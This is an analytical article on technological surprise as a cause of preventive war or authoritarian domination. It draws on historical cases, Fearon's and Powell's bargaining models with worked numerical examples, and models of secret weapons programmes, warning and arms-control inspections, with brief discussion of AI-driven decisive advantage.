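# Technological surprise as a cause of war or authoritarian dominance

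## What technological surprise means and how it could lead to war or domination

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. Experts had expected the launch, and the satellite had no immediate military use, yet it humiliated the United States and set off a costly competition in space and in missiles. Lehman (2016) writes in *“Sputnik-like” Events* that few technological surprises match Sputnik's impact.

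A technological surprise is a new capability, or a new use of an old one, that the people who must respond to it are not prepared for. Governments fear such surprises for two main reasons. A surprise might start a war, because a state that sees itself falling behind may prefer to fight early, or because leaders misjudge who would win. It might also let one state, or a small group inside a state, dominate everyone else. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed both fears. It is unclear whether either is well founded, or whether early warning would reduce the danger or increase it.

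### Definitions

The older meaning of the term is military. Michael Handel, a professor of naval strategy at the US Naval War College, wrote the standard article, "Technological Surprise in War", in 1987. Typical cases are weapons that one side faced in battle with no countermeasure ready, such as the acoustic torpedo that Germany used against Allied ships in 1943. *Technological Surprise and Resilience in Military Systems* (Kott, 2018) draws on Handel and describes how such a surprise usually unfolds. One side brings a weapon to the battlefield that the other did not expect, and the surprised side loses people, equipment or ground. If it survives the first shock, it develops countermeasures, often a mix of new tactics and new equipment, and the earlier balance of strength returns.

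The time it takes to adapt to a surprise varies. When Syria's new SA-6 anti-aircraft missiles surprised the Israeli air force in October 1973, a scientist at the Israeli arms maker Rafael quickly found a way to jam their radars. Soviet forces in Afghanistan needed about 18 months to adapt to the Stinger missiles that guerrillas began firing at their helicopters in 1986. Kott partly attributes the delay to junior officers who lacked initiative. In all these cases the war was already under way, so this kind of surprise can make an army lose a battle but does not explain why the war began.

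*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, applies the term "strategic technological surprise" only to developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and therefore require a major response. The developments must surprise decision makers responsible for policy. These leaders may still be surprised after a warning if they received it too early, thought the event improbable or had more urgent things to attend to. The Hoover definition extends well beyond Handel's subject, one side's advantage over an enemy in war, and can include technologies whose effects nobody intended.

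Their typology follows a technology through its life:

- Emergence: a scientific breakthrough overturns accepted understanding. Cold fusion would have been an example, had it worked. Langan Riekhof and Lin think this kind rare.
- Timing: people expect the technology, but not yet. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before American intelligence thought likely.
- Application: someone finds an unforeseen use for a thing already on the market, as soldiers in Ukraine did when they made hobby drones spot for artillery and drop grenades.
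- Diffusion: a technology spreads faster or further than institutions can adjust. Facebook began as a network for college students and within a decade was a source of news in many countries.
- Later effects: the consequences appear after years or decades, often in a different field. The printing press eventually helped to overturn structures of power. Asbestos turned out to cause cancer.
- Compounding effects: several technologies combine, as the internet did with personal computers and smartphones.

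They suspect that the greatest risk is failing to anticipate a technology's uses and long-run effects, more than missing an invention, because papers, patents and commercial activity now give ample notice of most new technology. That view may be too optimistic where states work in secret. An older list from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which the National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026) adopts in a study of US Army research, includes the revelation of a rival's hidden progress as a separate type of surprise. Its example is the Bombe, the machine that helped Britain read German messages enciphered with Enigma. The British kept the machine's existence classified until the mid-1970s, so a search of journals and patents would not have found it.

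The Hoover definition also makes it harder to study what surprises cause. Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that whether a development counts as strategic depends partly on the judgment of the policymakers who react to it. If only developments that call for a major response qualify, a study of strategic surprises will find a major response every time and leave out the shocks that governments dismissed. Defining surprise by unpreparedness alone is safer for studying causes because it leaves open what follows.

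### Surprise and power shift

Surprise depends on what people expected. A power shift is a change in how well each side would do if they fought, whether or not anyone foresaw it. Writers on the subject often treat the two as the same, although either can occur without the other.

| | Large power shift | Small power shift |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Russia's rearmament before 1914, which German leaders watched with alarm | The first American satellites of 1958, after Washington had announced its plans |
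| Not foreseen | The first Soviet atomic bomb, August 1949 | Sputnik 1, October 1957 |

Where Sputnik belongs depends heavily on whose expectations count. The Soviet government had said it would attempt a launch, and rocket experts believed it. But the US government did not prepare the public for coming second, and did not foresee that Americans would see second place as a sign of grave danger. Similarly, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025 shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin. Sputnik's column is also debatable, because a satellite that could only orbit and transmit changed little in a fight, but it foreshadowed long-range missiles that would change a great deal.

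A foreseen shift in power and a surprise affect the decision to go to war differently. A government that sees a large shift coming has both a motive to attack and the time to do it. A government that learns of a new weapon only after its rival has deployed it has missed the chance to stop it. Complete surprise therefore rules out one kind of war, an attack to prevent deployment. Partial warning is the difficult case, because leaders know enough to be frightened but can't be sure.

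Victims of surprise usually have partial warning. According to an essay in the defence journal War on the Rocks, they have historically had at least some inkling of what was coming, but could not decide in time or acted too late. *Capability Surprise*, a 2008 study by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, has a category of "known surprises", the few that the United States ought to be anticipating because of their character and impact.

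Strategic warning is notice of a coming capability or threat early enough for leaders to change policy. Its value depends on how they use the time and whether the warning is correct. A false alarm is a warning of a capability that does not exist or comes much later than forecast. In 2002 the US intelligence community assessed that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The invasion of 2003 was meant to forestall a shift in power, but American forces then found no evidence of the programmes, and no such shift had been under way.

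### Four routes from surprise to harm

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Suppose state A is stronger today but expects state B to overtake it once B's new weapon works. Both would be better off settling than fighting, and B may sincerely promise not to use its future strength against A if A leaves it alone. But nothing will hold B to that promise once it is stronger, so A has no reason to believe it. A rising state's inability to make a binding promise about how it will use its future strength is called the commitment problem. If A thinks the terms it will have to accept later are worse than a war today, it has a reason to fight, even if B has done nothing hostile and plans nothing hostile.

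A pre-emptive attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and wants to strike first. It expects that attack within hours or days, whereas a preventive attacker is looking years ahead. Evidence about one kind of decision does not fully apply to the other.

Nuclear weapons restrain both. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to retaliate with unacceptable damage. A preventive attack on such a state is close to suicidal, and the state itself has less need to fire early in a crisis, because it could still retaliate after being hit. A technology that could find hidden submarines, or intercept the missiles that survived a first strike, would weaken this restraint. It might do so even before it worked, if the state whose weapons it threatened believed that it would work.

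War can also start without anyone fearing decline, because each side misjudges the current balance of power. New technology makes misjudgement easier, since nobody has yet seen it used in war. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, cites research that found escalation more likely when states perceive an imbalance in capabilities, and an argument by Marina Favaro and Heather Williams that Russia invaded Ukraine partly out of misplaced confidence in its own technology. Tracy's own study of four Russian weapons in that war found expectations wrong in every case, some too high and some too low. A weapon can therefore surprise by failing, and Tracy thinks disappointment is the more common outcome in general. His sample is small, however, and consists only of long-range precision strike weapons.

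States also deliberately mislead their rivals about their strength. Meir Finkel's book *On Flexibility*, in its chapter *Prediction and Intelligence*, reports that Handel divides such deception into two kinds. A state may hide its strength so that the enemy underestimates it, as the Soviet Union did before 1941 and Israel did before 1967, or it may exaggerate its strength to deter, as Hitler and Mussolini did in the 1930s. An enemy who underestimates a state may attack it rashly. Exaggeration may keep a state safe for a while, but it can also persuade a frightened rival to arm, or to strike before the supposed advantage grows.

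Reckless racing is a slower danger. Each side speeds up its own programme for fear of the other's and accepts risks that it would otherwise refuse. According to the National Academies, the victim of a surprise may rush work on competing technologies and countermeasures, and make more mistakes as a result. Fear of a surprise can cause the same haste before one occurs. During the Second World War, German scientists tested chaff, metallic strips that confuse radar, but Germany cancelled the programme so that the British would not learn of the idea. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. Handel concluded that a state should assume its enemy knows as much as it does, and stay a step ahead. This is sensible advice for one government, but when two governments follow it, each treats its own progress as evidence of the other's, and neither has a natural place to stop.

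Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, saw the same loop in the Cold War. Finkel quotes his remark that the Soviets should have realised in 1957 that what they were building and boasting about would appreciably affect their military needs in the mid-1960s. A race that does not end in war can still cause accidents, lead countries to deploy weapons before anyone understands them, or make each side's later moves look more threatening than they are.

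The remaining route is domination by the side that gets ahead, which needs no war if rivals give in. It starts with first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by having a capability before its rivals, for as long as the lead lasts. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis at the US Air Force's Air University, compares leads in early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft. The radar lead and the American atomic lead over the Soviet Union were short. The stealth lead lasted much longer, though the United States mostly used the aircraft against far weaker opponents than the one they were built for. Brow attributes the differences to politics, scientific and industrial capacity, secrecy, and how well a state fits the technology into its strategy. Three cases are too few to show which of these matters most, but they give little support to the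 idea that the most powerful weapon brings the longest lead.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead big enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s was not big enough. Some people expect AI to be different because it might speed up its own development. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. If such systems can do AI research, they may improve their successors, which then do the research even faster. The resulting rapid rise in capability is called an intelligence explosion. It could end in superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at most cognitive work. A lead of a few months at the start might then become an enormous gap, because the leader's progress would accelerate while its rivals were still working at the old pace.

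For that gap to become domination, the leader must turn research ability into military or economic power, which takes factories and time. Its rivals must fail to copy the system, steal it or attack while they still can, and the leader must be willing to use its power. Domination can also happen inside a country. Authoritarian consolidation means that a ruler or group gains power that opponents at home or abroad can no longer check or reverse. A ruler might do this at home with a technology that gives no great advantage over foreign armies.

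These dangers are linked. Fear of being dominated gives states a motive to race and to attack preventively, whether or not domination is feasible. A mistaken belief in a decisive advantage could therefore start a war, even though a state that really had such an advantage would not need to fight one.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers the whole question. Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about power and information, but not how often those assumptions hold. Case histories show what leaders knew and feared, though historians choose striking cases and cannot rerun them. Statistics can show whether attacks become more frequent when power shifts, but the measures of power are crude and there is no past case of AGI. Experts can reason about unprecedented events, with little to check their arguments against. Wargames reveal options and misunderstandings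 that analysts overlooked, although the players do not bear the consequences. The recent conduct of governments is evidence of real behaviour, but it covers a short period and much of it is secret. The record of past forecasts shows how far to trust warnings in general, but not whether the next one is true.

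## Bargaining models of a sudden shift in power

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. If both knew roughly how a war would end, they could divide the disputed land or influence accordingly and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) took the central puzzle to be why rational states fight anyway. His solution is now one of the leading explanations of preventive attack.

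### Why a settlement should exist

In Fearon's illustration, two states dispute 100 dollars. Either can start a war that costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30 dollars. The same logic holds when one state is much stronger. If state A would beat state B with probability p, and war costs them cA and cB as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. A higher p shifts the range in A's favor but does not close it.

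Fearon assumed that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that states can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that deals better than war exist even without these assumptions. If two states both want a holy city and will not share it, they could draw lots for it at odds that match their military strength. Each would have the same chance of getting the city as in a war, without the destruction. But the loser could refuse to hand the city over.

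Rational leaders can also fail to reach a deal because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to bluff about it. If both sides in the 100-dollar dispute expect certain victory, each will demand at least 80 dollars, and no split can satisfy them. Secret weapons make this problem worse because revealing them gives the enemy a chance to prepare, so a government may have no safe way to prove that the balance of power has changed. Fearon notes that a rising state may even seek a fight to prove it. After a complete technological surprise, war is more likely to result from private information than from fear of decline, because the victim did not see its decline coming.

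The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is bluffing, both understand each other's aims perfectly, and they agree on who would win today and who would win in five years. In these models, a "sudden" shift is a fast one that both sides foresee.

Powell thinks formal work has paid too much attention to bluffing. On his reading, Britain fought in 1939 because it had become confident that it would never be willing to grant what Hitler wanted, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him. Better information about a rival can therefore make war more likely.

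### The condition for preventive war

Fearon's model runs over many periods. In each period, the rising state, A, proposes a division of the good, and the declining state, B, either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the whole good forever. A would win with probability p₁ in the first period and a higher probability, p₂, in every later period. Both states value a benefit one period away at δ times its value today, where δ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. War reduces B's payoff by c.

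Once A is strong, it will demand as much as B would give up rather than fight, and B knows this in advance. The most that A can do for B now is to let it have the whole good in the first period. That may not be enough. B attacks in the first period if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

B attacks when its loss of strength is too large relative to its cost of war. The left side of the inequality is the rise in A's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted because it lies in the future. The right side is B's cost of war, which counts for less the more patient B is, because B bears that cost once while the benefits continue over a long time.

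Fearon interprets the 1991 Gulf War as a war fought over the terms of a later peace, not from fear of a later attack. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. The declining state, B, also has a commitment problem. If B could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, the rising state, A, would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would not need to attack now. But B can't credibly make that commitment, because once A is stronger, B will prefer to accept the worse terms.

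Powell restated the condition in a form that also covers coups and civil wars. In his version, peace breaks down if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting increases from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the part of the total that remains after each side has received what it could get by fighting today.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a disputed good yields 1 in every period and the discount factor is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but only 0.2 once its rival's new weapon is ready. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to it.

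Suppose the weapon will be ready next period. The rising state could then get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 7, whatever it promises today. That leaves at most 3 for the declining state. Even if the declining state keeps the whole good this period, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to it. War now is worth 6, so it fights. The rising state gets 2, which brings the total to 8 instead of the 10 available without war. Both states would have been better off with a binding promise to split the stream, with 7 going to the declining state and 3 to the rising state.

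Powell's comparison gives the same answer. The amount the rising state could secure by fighting goes from 2 to 7, or to 6.3 after discounting. The discounted increase of 4.3 is larger than the bargaining surplus of 2.

Now let the same shift happen in equal steps over several periods, with the declining state keeping the whole good in the meantime.

| Periods the shift takes | Most the declining state can get in peace | Value of fighting now | Result |
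|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.70 | 6 | War |
| 3 | 4.90 | 6 | War |
| 5 | 5.87 | 6 | War |
| 6 | 6.28 | 6 | A bargain exists |

The rival ends up equally strong in every row. With six periods, the declining state enjoys the good for long enough (a benefit worth 4.69 today) that the poor terms afterwards (worth 1.59 today) no longer justify a war. The speed of a shift therefore matters as well as its size, and a measure that only slows a rival's programme can keep the peace.

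Krainin (2015) showed that even a relatively slow shift can cause a preventive war if it persists. In the five-period row, for example, the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.1 a period. No single step exceeds the surplus in Powell's comparison, but the steps together make peace worth less than war.

Krainin also found that a shift in power may cause war only after a delay. The six-period bargain depends on an even decline. If the declining state's chance of winning instead stayed at 0.7 for six periods and then suddenly fell to 0.2, the state would have no reason to attack immediately, because it could hold most of the good and attack later at the same odds. In the last period before the drop, it would again face a choice between 6 and 3.7, and it would fight. Longer notice of a sudden drop would only postpone the war, unless the two sides used the time to change the terms.

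All these figures assume that the rising state, once strong, takes no more than it could win by force. Fearon assumes that it takes everything the declining state would give up rather than fight. That leaves the declining state 1 instead of 3, and makes peace with a one-period shift worth only 1.9 to it. A one-period rise in the rising state's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.35 would then be enough to cause a war, whereas under the first assumption the chance could rise to 0.54 without causing one. The danger of a given weapon therefore depends heavily on what the declining state expects to keep in later bargaining, which is hard for anyone to know.

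### First strikes and the price of deterrence

Powell found that pre-emptive attacks have a similar structure. When striking first brings a large advantage, a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against itself. If war destroys a tenth of the disputed good, no division of it will keep both states from attacking once a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it strikes first than when its opponent does.

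Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology before then. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of safe agreements, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

A new weapon could also make war attractive without shifting the balance of power, if it made peace too expensive. Powell models a state that must arm in every period to deter its rival, and shows that the state may prefer to fight once if permanent defence costs more than war. President Eisenhower raised a similar concern in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the cost of being ready indefinitely to out-destroy the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial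 government.

### Windows of opportunity

Fearon credits the political scientist Stephen Van Evera with an unusually full treatment of promises in preventive war. Van Evera calls a state's impending or continuing decline a window. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack successfully, and a window of vulnerability is a growing exposure to attack. A state that expects to fall from dominance to helplessness faces both. Some windows last for years because economies or armies grow at different rates, and others last for weeks because one side mobilises faster.

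Van Evera expects windows to be dangerous even when no state deliberately chooses war. A declining state has less time for diplomacy, trusts agreements less and takes more risks. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, backed a quick blow against Serbia although it might bring war with Russia and France, and said that if war must come it was better now than in a year or two. The worked example shows why a leader might reason this way. With a six-period shift, peace is better than war by only 0.28, so a state in that position would lose little if a gamble led to war.

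A window can also lead the rising state to move first. Although it would generally prefer to keep the peace until it is stronger, it knows that its rival is tempted to attack, and may act first if it sees a benefit in doing so. Van Evera argues that fear of such an attack contributed to Russia's early mobilisation in 1914. Formal models of a pure power shift omit this danger because in them only the declining state has a reason to start a war.

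### Changing the assumptions

**A rising state that fears attack has a reason to limit its own growth.** In the one-period example, it could stop growing when its chance of winning reached 0.54. Its rival would then have no reason to fight, provided the rival could count on the milder terms. Fearon sees the same logic in the old European practice of "compensation", by which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals to gain some as well.

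A limit on developing a weapon works only if the other side can check it and the rising state cannot quickly undo it. Otherwise, a promise to stop developing the weapon is no more binding than a promise not to use it. Giving up a source of strength creates a similar problem, because the other side cannot commit not to use its gain against the state that made the concession. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it believed Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a binding promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

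Van Evera is pessimistic about such deals because diplomacy usually cannot control the forces that open windows. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro give more reason for hope. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, in Political Violence at a Glance, summarises their argument that dangerously large and fast shifts in power come from decisions, such as a decision to build nuclear weapons, while economic growth is too slow to cause them. It contrasts the rise of Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran's nuclear programme. Rivals can bargain over a decision but not over a growth rate, although they can also try to reverse the decision by force.

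**War cannot stop the shift.** In Fearon's model, the winner of a war keeps the disputed good forever, which real victors seldom do. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. Suppose that a defeated rival eventually recovers and obtains the terms that the shift would have brought anyway. If the other figures in the one-period example stay the same, an attack is worthwhile only if victory delays the rival by at least eight periods. A government that expects a shorter delay should accept the decline or look for an option with smaller losses than a full war. Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, notes that even a limited shift can trigger a limited preventive strike. Such a strike involves smaller losses, so it can be worthwhile for a shorter delay.

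**Both sides have nuclear weapons.** In the one-period example, the declining state stops preferring war once the damage to each side would exceed about 2.2, which is less than a quarter of the value of the disputed good. A nuclear war would do damage far greater than the value of most disputed goods. In the model, the declining state therefore has no reason to launch an all-out preventive attack over territory or influence when both sides have a second-strike capability.

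In Fearon's model, however, the costs of war are relative to the stakes. If leaders believe that the coming shift threatens their state's survival, the same destruction weighs less, and a desperate attack becomes less absurd. The shift might also be the loss of the threatened state's own deterrent, because the rival is developing a way to destroy it. Attacking now would still bring retaliation from the weapons the rival already has. If only territory or influence is at stake, the threatened state does best in the model by giving way, and the rival dominates without a war. In practice it would have other options, such as hiding its weapons better or preparing to fire them sooner, though the latter would create a new danger.

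### Do leaders reason this way?

Critics object that power shifts constantly and that governments seldom respond by starting a war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and claims that no democracy has ever begun a preventive one. Fearon himself cites Levy's judgment that preventive motives alone are rarely enough to cause war, and doubts that they were enough in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growth, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria have its way.

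One reply is that the model predicts war only when the shift is large and fast and the expected cost of fighting is low, and most shifts do not meet that description. This is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test must measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, which figures for observed power do not show.

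Another reply is that leaders have often talked in these terms. Admiral Osami Nagano, Japan's naval chief of staff, told colleagues in September 1941 that Japan had a chance of winning then but was growing weaker while its enemy grew stronger. In the crisis of July 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, said that Germany would never again find France and Russia so unprepared. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, even said that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

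Remarks like Nagano's are limited evidence that fear of decline causes wars, because an official who already wants a war has good reason to tell his colleagues that time is running out. Quotations from the eve of wars also leave out the governments that feared decline and did not attack. Taylor's "every" and Levy's "rarely" can both be right only if fear of decline is a common motive that needs other causes to produce a war. Fearon takes roughly this view of 1914, when fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

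The claim about democracies is weaker still. It predates the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it conflicts with Van Evera's account of the 1956 war, in which Israel attacked Egypt partly to forestall the effect of Egypt's large arms deal with Czechoslovakia.

Governments are also not always unified. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that leaves its country worse off, if winning improves the faction's chances of staying in power. Such a faction could talk publicly about national decline while worrying mainly about losing its own hold on power.

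The rival explanation, that states fight because they hide their true strength, fits the historical record even less well. If states often fought for this reason, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that the opponent is militarily stronger than they had thought, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this.

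## Models of secret programmes, warning and races

Fearon's model assumes that both sides see a shift in power coming and agree on its size and date. Governments seldom know that much about a rival's weapons research. They may not know whether the rival has a programme, how close it is to success, or how strong the rival already is. Later models address each of these unknowns, and others cover races for a technology that nobody has yet.

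### Secret decisions to arm

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, treat a shift in power as a state's choice. One state decides whether to invest in a weapon, and its rival decides whether to attack before the weapon is ready. If the rival can see the first state's decision, peace holds because the first state knows that investing would provoke an attack. If the rival cannot see it, the first state is tempted to build the weapon in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may therefore attack without conclusive evidence.

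A small game shows how bad this can get. It uses the figures from the earlier worked example, in which the stronger state's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.2 once the weaker state has its weapon. It also assumes that the two states would otherwise split the good 7 to 3, that building the weapon costs the weaker state 1.8, and that the weapon would be ready next period. Each cell lists the stronger state's payoff first.

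| | Stronger state attacks | Stronger state waits |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker state builds | 6, 0.2 | 3.4, 4.8 |
| Weaker state does not build | 6, 2 | 7, 3 |

If the stronger state never attacked, the weaker one would always build, and if the weaker one always built, the stronger one would always attack. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, with the weaker state building 28% of the time and the stronger state attacking 50% of the time. Since the stronger state cannot tell whether the weaker one is building, 72% of its attacks hit a state that was building nothing. Mistaken attacks become more common if war is less damaging to the stronger state. If it lost 0.5 from war instead of 1, the weaker state would build half as often, but the stronger state would attack as often as before, and 86% of the attacks would be mistaken.

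Imperfect detection can restore peace. If the stronger state had a 40% chance of catching the programme in time and attacked only on evidence, the weaker state would do better not to build. The stronger state would then have no reason to attack on suspicion.

Uncertainty about the present balance of power can arise in a similar way. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets. Each chooses how much to arm, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight a war whose outcome depends on how much each has armed. In a large class of such models, each state gains by keeping the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If a state always bought 100 missiles and its rival relied on this, the state could buy 80, save the money and still get the terms that 100 would earn. The rival would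 therefore be foolish to keep relying on the number. Meirowitz and Sartori think this explains why governments spend heavily on secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

### Programmes whose progress is uncertain

Often a government knows that its rival is working on a weapon but not when the work will succeed. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, treat success as partly a matter of luck. Two states bargain in each period over a stream of benefits, and either may go to war. After every peaceful period, the state without the weapon obtains it with probability λ. The state that already has the weapon attacks if

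λ × (Δp − cA − cB) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − (p − cA)

Here p is the state's chance of winning today, Δp is how far that chance falls once its rival has the weapon, cA and cB are the two sides' costs of war per period as shares of the benefits, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is the future loss the state risks by waiting. The right side is what it gains this period by staying at peace if its rival concedes everything.

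With the earlier figures (p = 0.7, Δp = 0.5, costs of 0.1 each and δ = 0.9), the state attacks if λ is above about 0.15. A shift that is certain to come next period (λ = 1) therefore causes war, but the same shift with a 10% chance per period (λ = 0.1) does not. If the shift is smaller than the combined costs of war, the state does not attack even when the shift is certain.

War therefore depends on what leaders expect, and they may be wrong. A state may attack when no shift would have occurred, or hold back just before a large one.

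Real programmes usually get closer to success over time. When Bas and Coe let λ rise from period to period, the state with the weapon prefers to watch and wait, putting off the costs of war until its rival is close. But the rival may get lucky and finish early. A government can therefore suffer a technological surprise even if it correctly judged that the risk was too small to justify a war.

The rival has a reason to hide its progress even when everyone knows about the programme. If the watching state could see that progress, it would attack just before the rival succeeded, and the rival would suffer a war and get no weapon. If the watching state cannot see the progress, it has to estimate the chance of success in each period from its own experience and the rival's technical skill. For a difficult technology, that chance is spread over many years and is small in each period, so the watching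 state may never think the threat urgent enough for war.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Bas and Coe divide the programme into an early and a late stage. The observer occasionally gets a signal of the programme's stage. The observer attacks if it learns that the programme is in the late stage, provided war is then worthwhile. It may also attack after enough periods without a signal, because it has grown too suspicious to wait.

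Silence from a secret programme is more dangerous when the late stage is slower than the early one, because an observer's suspicion then rises further. Suppose a programme has a 30% chance per period of reaching the late stage and, once there, a 20% chance per period of producing a weapon. An observer who hears nothing should put the chance that the programme is in the late stage at 26% after one period, 54% after three and 87% after ten. If the two figures are reversed, the observer's suspicion never exceeds 58%, however long the silence lasts, because a programme that had reached the late stage long ago would probably have produced a weapon, which the model assumes everyone would notice.

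The same rules can produce a surprise weapon, a string of crises or a war against a programme that was far from success. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, attributes much of the variation in behaviour over time to chance, which affects when the programme advances and when the other side finds out. If so, a single case of peace or war is weak evidence of whether the government's policy was wise.

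*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives a reason to think that models with a known shift in power exaggerate the danger of war. In its model, states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities, and revise those estimates over time. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than when states know the shift in advance, because a government that doubts its forecast has less reason to accept the certain losses of war. This is reassuring about vague fears of decline, but less so about secret programmes, where doubt about what a rival is doing can itself lead to attack.

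### No warning, late warning and early warning

With the same figures and a shift that comes in a single step, the stronger state's response depends on when it finds out.

| When the stronger state learns of the weapon | Value of fighting | Value of not fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the weapon is ready | 1 | 3 | No attack, but much worse terms |
| One period before | 6 | 3.7 at most | Preventive attack |
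| Many periods before | 6, for as long as the weapon is not ready | Depends on how it uses the time | A bargain, a countermeasure or a cheaper attack |

Warning can raise or lower the risk of war. Late warning raises it compared with no warning, because the stronger state learns of the danger while an attack can still succeed but has no time to try anything else. Early warning is safer than late warning only if one or both states use the extra time. The stronger state could develop a countermeasure. In this example, a countermeasure that kept its chance of winning at 46% or better would remove its reason to attack. Or the two states could agree to slow the shift to the six-period pace that left room for a bargain in the earlier example. If they do neither, they will be in the same position as with late warning once the date is near.

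Early warning also allows the kind of limited strike that Levy describes, perhaps on a single laboratory or factory. Bas and Coe leave limited strikes out of their 2012 model because such strikes would happen for the same reasons as a full war, though they note that a limited strike might have to be repeated.

The peace in the first row of the table depends on the stronger state suspecting nothing. Once leaders know that a rival could be building in secret, Debs and Monteiro's model applies, and having no evidence of a programme does not reassure them. By contrast, Bas and Coe argue that states are less likely to fight over a future technology if they cannot forecast what it will be, because they do not know whom it will favour.

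Time to negotiate does not guarantee a deal either. Bas and Coe, studying agreements to stop nuclear programmes, find that a deal is most likely when a programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, and less likely in between. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions and a late one on the threat of immediate conflict, yet the late deal must offer the state developing the weapons more. A state that expects this better offer will refuse the early one and keep building. An observer with excellent early warning might then spend years watching a programme that it can neither end through a deal nor yet justify attacking.

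Better intelligence can encourage a programme, according to the 2016 paper. One plausible reason is that an observer that trusts its monitoring has less need to attack on suspicion, which gives the programme more time to finish. Delaying a programme can also encourage it. The result suggests that more surveillance does not always help, but not that it usually backfires. In the small game above, a modest chance of detection was enough to keep the peace.

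### Transparency and security

If secrecy leads to mistaken wars, an innocent state seems to have a strong reason to be open, but simply declaring its innocence will not convince its rival. Bas and Coe point out that a state would claim slow progress whether or not it was true, so its rival should ignore the claim. Inspections that the rival can verify are more useful. A state whose programme is going slowly may have to accept them to prevent an attack, while a state that is progressing fast will put them off. Refusal is therefore suspicious, though an innocent state may also refuse.

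A state may refuse inspections because the inspectors would learn too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also show the other side where the monitored state's forces are and how to defeat them. If no form of monitoring can prove compliance without revealing too much, the two sides cannot agree to limit arms, even when both would prefer that to an arms race.

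In the small game, the weaker state would accept inspections only if what they revealed raised the stronger state's chance of winning by less than 5 percentage points. Without inspections, the weaker state can expect a payoff of 2.5, despite facing an even chance of attack. Harmless inspections would give it 3. If the findings raised the stronger state's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, and the split of the good shifted to match, the weaker state would get only 2. It would therefore refuse, although a refusal leaves the two states with less in total. The stronger state could promise not to use what it learned, but this is the commitment problem again, with the inspecting state now the one that cannot commit.

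States sometimes choose to reveal their secret capabilities. Doing so can deter or intimidate a rival, which may outweigh the risk of letting it prepare. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Green and Austin Long expect states to reveal capabilities that the rival could not easily counter, or that they could replace, and to hide those that are unique and fragile. The capabilities a rival displays may therefore be a poor guide to its most surprising weapons. Software and other capabilities that lose their value once an enemy understands them would be especially hard to reveal, and so especially likely to cause surprise.

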